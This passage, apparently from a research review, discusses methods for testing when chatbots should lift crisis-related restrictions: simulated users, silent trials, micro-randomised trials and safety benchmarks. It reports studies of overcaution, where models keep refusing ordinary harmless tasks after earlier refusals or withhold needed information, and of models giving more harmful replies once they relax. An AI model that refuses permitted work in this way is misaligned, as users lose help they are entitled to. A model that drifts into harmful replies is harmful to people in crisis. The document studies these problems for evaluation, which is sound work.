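Simulation avoids the replay problem because a simulated user can react to whichever model is answering. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated 32,555 conversations between teenagers and 18 chatbots. To compare the teenagers' reactions fairly, it copied the conversation at set points, such as when the chatbot refused a request, and continued each copy with a different reaction. When no prompt told the chatbot that the user was a teenager, pushback from the teenager raised failure rates on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse by 10 to 12 percentage points.

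A service could copy a conversation at the trigger in the same way and continue each copy under a different release rule. It would know when the simulated Dana recovered, because it would have written that into her instructions, so the simulation can't show how long real crises last. If the designers assume that she recovers in ten turns, a rule suited to a ten-turn recovery will score best.

Simulated users may also calm down too easily. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 real people and found that the simulated users were too cooperative, were too similar in style and showed too little realistic frustration. Tests with such users would make lifting a restriction early look safer than it is, and a long restriction look less annoying than it is.

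Simulated users can also keep conversations going too long. In *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), a test of customer service agents, 55% of simulated conversations had at least six user turns, compared with 24% of real ones. A rule that requires three calm turns would therefore have time to take effect far more often in simulation than in real use. The simulation still correctly identified the best and worst versions of the agent, but it reversed the order of the middle two. *SimulatorArena* (2025) concludes that simulators can be an effective, low-cost substitute for people. Simulation is probably accurate enough to reject bad rules, but not to choose between requiring three calm turns and requiring four.

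A simulation puts no user in danger, so its ethical limits mostly concern the scenarios and transcripts. If a realistic scenario draws on a real person's crisis, that person should have consented or be impossible to identify. The clinicians who wrote scenarios for Mock and colleagues removed identifying details. The researchers also withheld the full scenarios and transcripts because some contain requests for suicide methods or accounts of abuse.

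### Silent trials

In a silent trial, a new system runs on real cases as they arrive, but nobody acts on its results. *The silent trial* describes such a trial of software that predicts a kidney blockage in infants. The software's score for distinguishing infants with the blockage from those without it fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 in the trial, which is no better than guessing. The patients' ages and the image format, among other things, had changed. After the researchers corrected for these changes, the score rose to between 0.85 and 0.91.

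A chatbot service could run the three-score rule for a month without enforcing it and record when it would have restricted and released each user. Reviewers could then judge a sample of those decisions. This would show how often the rule would trigger, whether its scores had drifted, and whether it treated nurses or people with long illnesses differently from everyone else.

A silent trial wouldn't show whether the rule helps. *High Time for Pathology AI* makes the same point about software for examining tissue samples: a silent trial can measure the software's accuracy but can't directly establish that it saves time. As in a replay, chatbot users in a silent trial are also still reacting to the old rule, which is a problem for both methods.

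Silent trials raise an ethical problem when the new rule detects an emergency that the old one misses, such as an overdose. The service can't wait until the end of the month to act on that result. It has to decide beforehand which results it will act on immediately, even though each intervention weakens the comparison between the rules. Ethics committees may still need to approve the study. According to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research‐Part 4*, silent medical studies typically qualify for a faster review but must check for bias across groups of patients.

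### Randomised release times

Measuring the effect of the release time requires an experiment that varies it. Health app researchers already use a suitable design, the micro-randomised trial. *Designing m-Health interventions for precision mental health support* describes how the app randomly chooses an action at each decision point and then measures a short-term outcome, such as mood over the next hour. One person might go through more than 100 decisions in four months. A planned 12-week trial of the mental health app Wysa, described in *Evaluating and Optimizing Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions in a Digital Mental Health Intervention*, uses this design. Micro-randomised trials can also vary the criteria or timing of a decision rule.

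When a restriction meets the usual release test, the service could randomly either lift it or keep it for three more turns. It would then compare how many people in each group triggered the restriction again, how many left and how people rated the help they got. Everyone would count in their original group, including those who left, so a rule couldn't look better by driving people away. Randomising once per restriction would be safer than randomising every turn, since the effect of switching a restriction on or off may carry over to the next few messages.

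The trial should include only low-risk users, such as those with no stated plan whose estimated risk is already below the 2% target. They should have agreed to take part, preferably before any crisis. If the trial compares the current release time with a longer one, nobody loses protection earlier than they otherwise would. If the longer time makes no difference, the service has some reason to test a slightly shorter one next.

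Even a trial of people rated low-risk would include some who are in danger. The trial would need about 3,800 people in each group to detect a rise in repeat triggers from 2% to 3% with the usual 80% power and 5% significance level. At an estimated risk just under 2%, roughly 150 of those 7,600 people would still be in danger. A person should therefore monitor the results and be able to stop the trial.

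Severe harm is much harder to study. If lifting restrictions early doubled the rate of suicide attempts from 1 to 2 in 100,000, detecting the increase would take about 2.4 million people in each group. A trial limited to low-risk users also can't show what is safe for people at high risk, who are the main reason for the restriction. Services will have to keep relying on clinical studies and expert judgement for high-risk users.

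### Do safety benchmarks measure release?

Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 increasingly test long conversations, but most measure how a chatbot behaves as danger grows. Liao and colleagues come close to supplying what the four measures need, with 960 conversations of 20 turns each and a risk level for every user message. But they designed every simulated user to be having suicidal thoughts or planning suicide, and included no recovery stage. Mishra and colleagues score their monitor on how many turns it takes to detect a risky conversation and how often it flags a harmless one, but not on how soon a flag clears. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) found that concerning behaviour accumulated over turns across 810 simulated conversations, but this does not show what should happen once the user is better.

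Other benchmarks measure caution that lasts too long. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) tracks refusals of harmless requests over 20 turns. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) placed earlier refusals in the conversation and then gave the model ordinary tasks. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly refused none of these tasks when there were no earlier refusals, but 14.8% after 20 refusals. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the rate rose only to 0.8%. DeVilling saw similar but much stronger lingering caution in ChatGPT.

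Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test of recovery from a false alarm in *Useless but Safe?*. They began with 398 requests that looked harmful but had a harmless purpose, such as a marketing student asking how to impersonate a celebrity online. At first, the 14 models tested gave between 10.5% and 37.6% of the harmless information the user needed. After the user explained the purpose, this rose to between 37.0% and 75.2%. Complaining about the refusal without explaining anything made the next answer less useful than average.

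Zheng and colleagues also found that harmful replies increased with this recovery. The share of conversations containing one rose from 7.9% to 12.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 9.4% to 65.0% for Qwen3-Next-80B. A test of release rules should likewise count both restrictions lifted wrongly and restrictions kept too long, or it will favour whichever model lifts them fastest. But Zheng and colleagues tested learned behaviour rather than a restriction imposed by software, and none of their users was dangerous or in crisis.

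For distress, the closest measures are small parts of larger tests. One of the 19 scores in *EMPATH* (2026), a benchmark for emotional-support chatbots, rates whether the chatbot reassesses risk as it changes. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026), an AI judge praised a chatbot for a crisis message that was "appropriately dropped once user clarified". Neither measure shows how many turns the caution should last.

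Nepal and colleagues measured how cautious chatbots were after the user changed the subject, but the result depends on how caution is defined. Gemini 3.7 Flash returned to recommending outside help in nearly every conversation, yet it asked about the user's safety in only 0.7% of its replies after the change, compared with 90.7% for GPT-5.6 Luna. The researchers consider it unclear how persistent a chatbot should be, and their script can't show this, because a user who starts talking about medieval history hasn't necessarily recovered.

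None of these benchmarks measures how long a software restriction stays on after the user recovers. Researchers could measure this by adding a recovery stage to conversations like those of Liao and colleagues. They could also include users who only pretend to recover and users who were never at risk, then report all four measures for each release rule.
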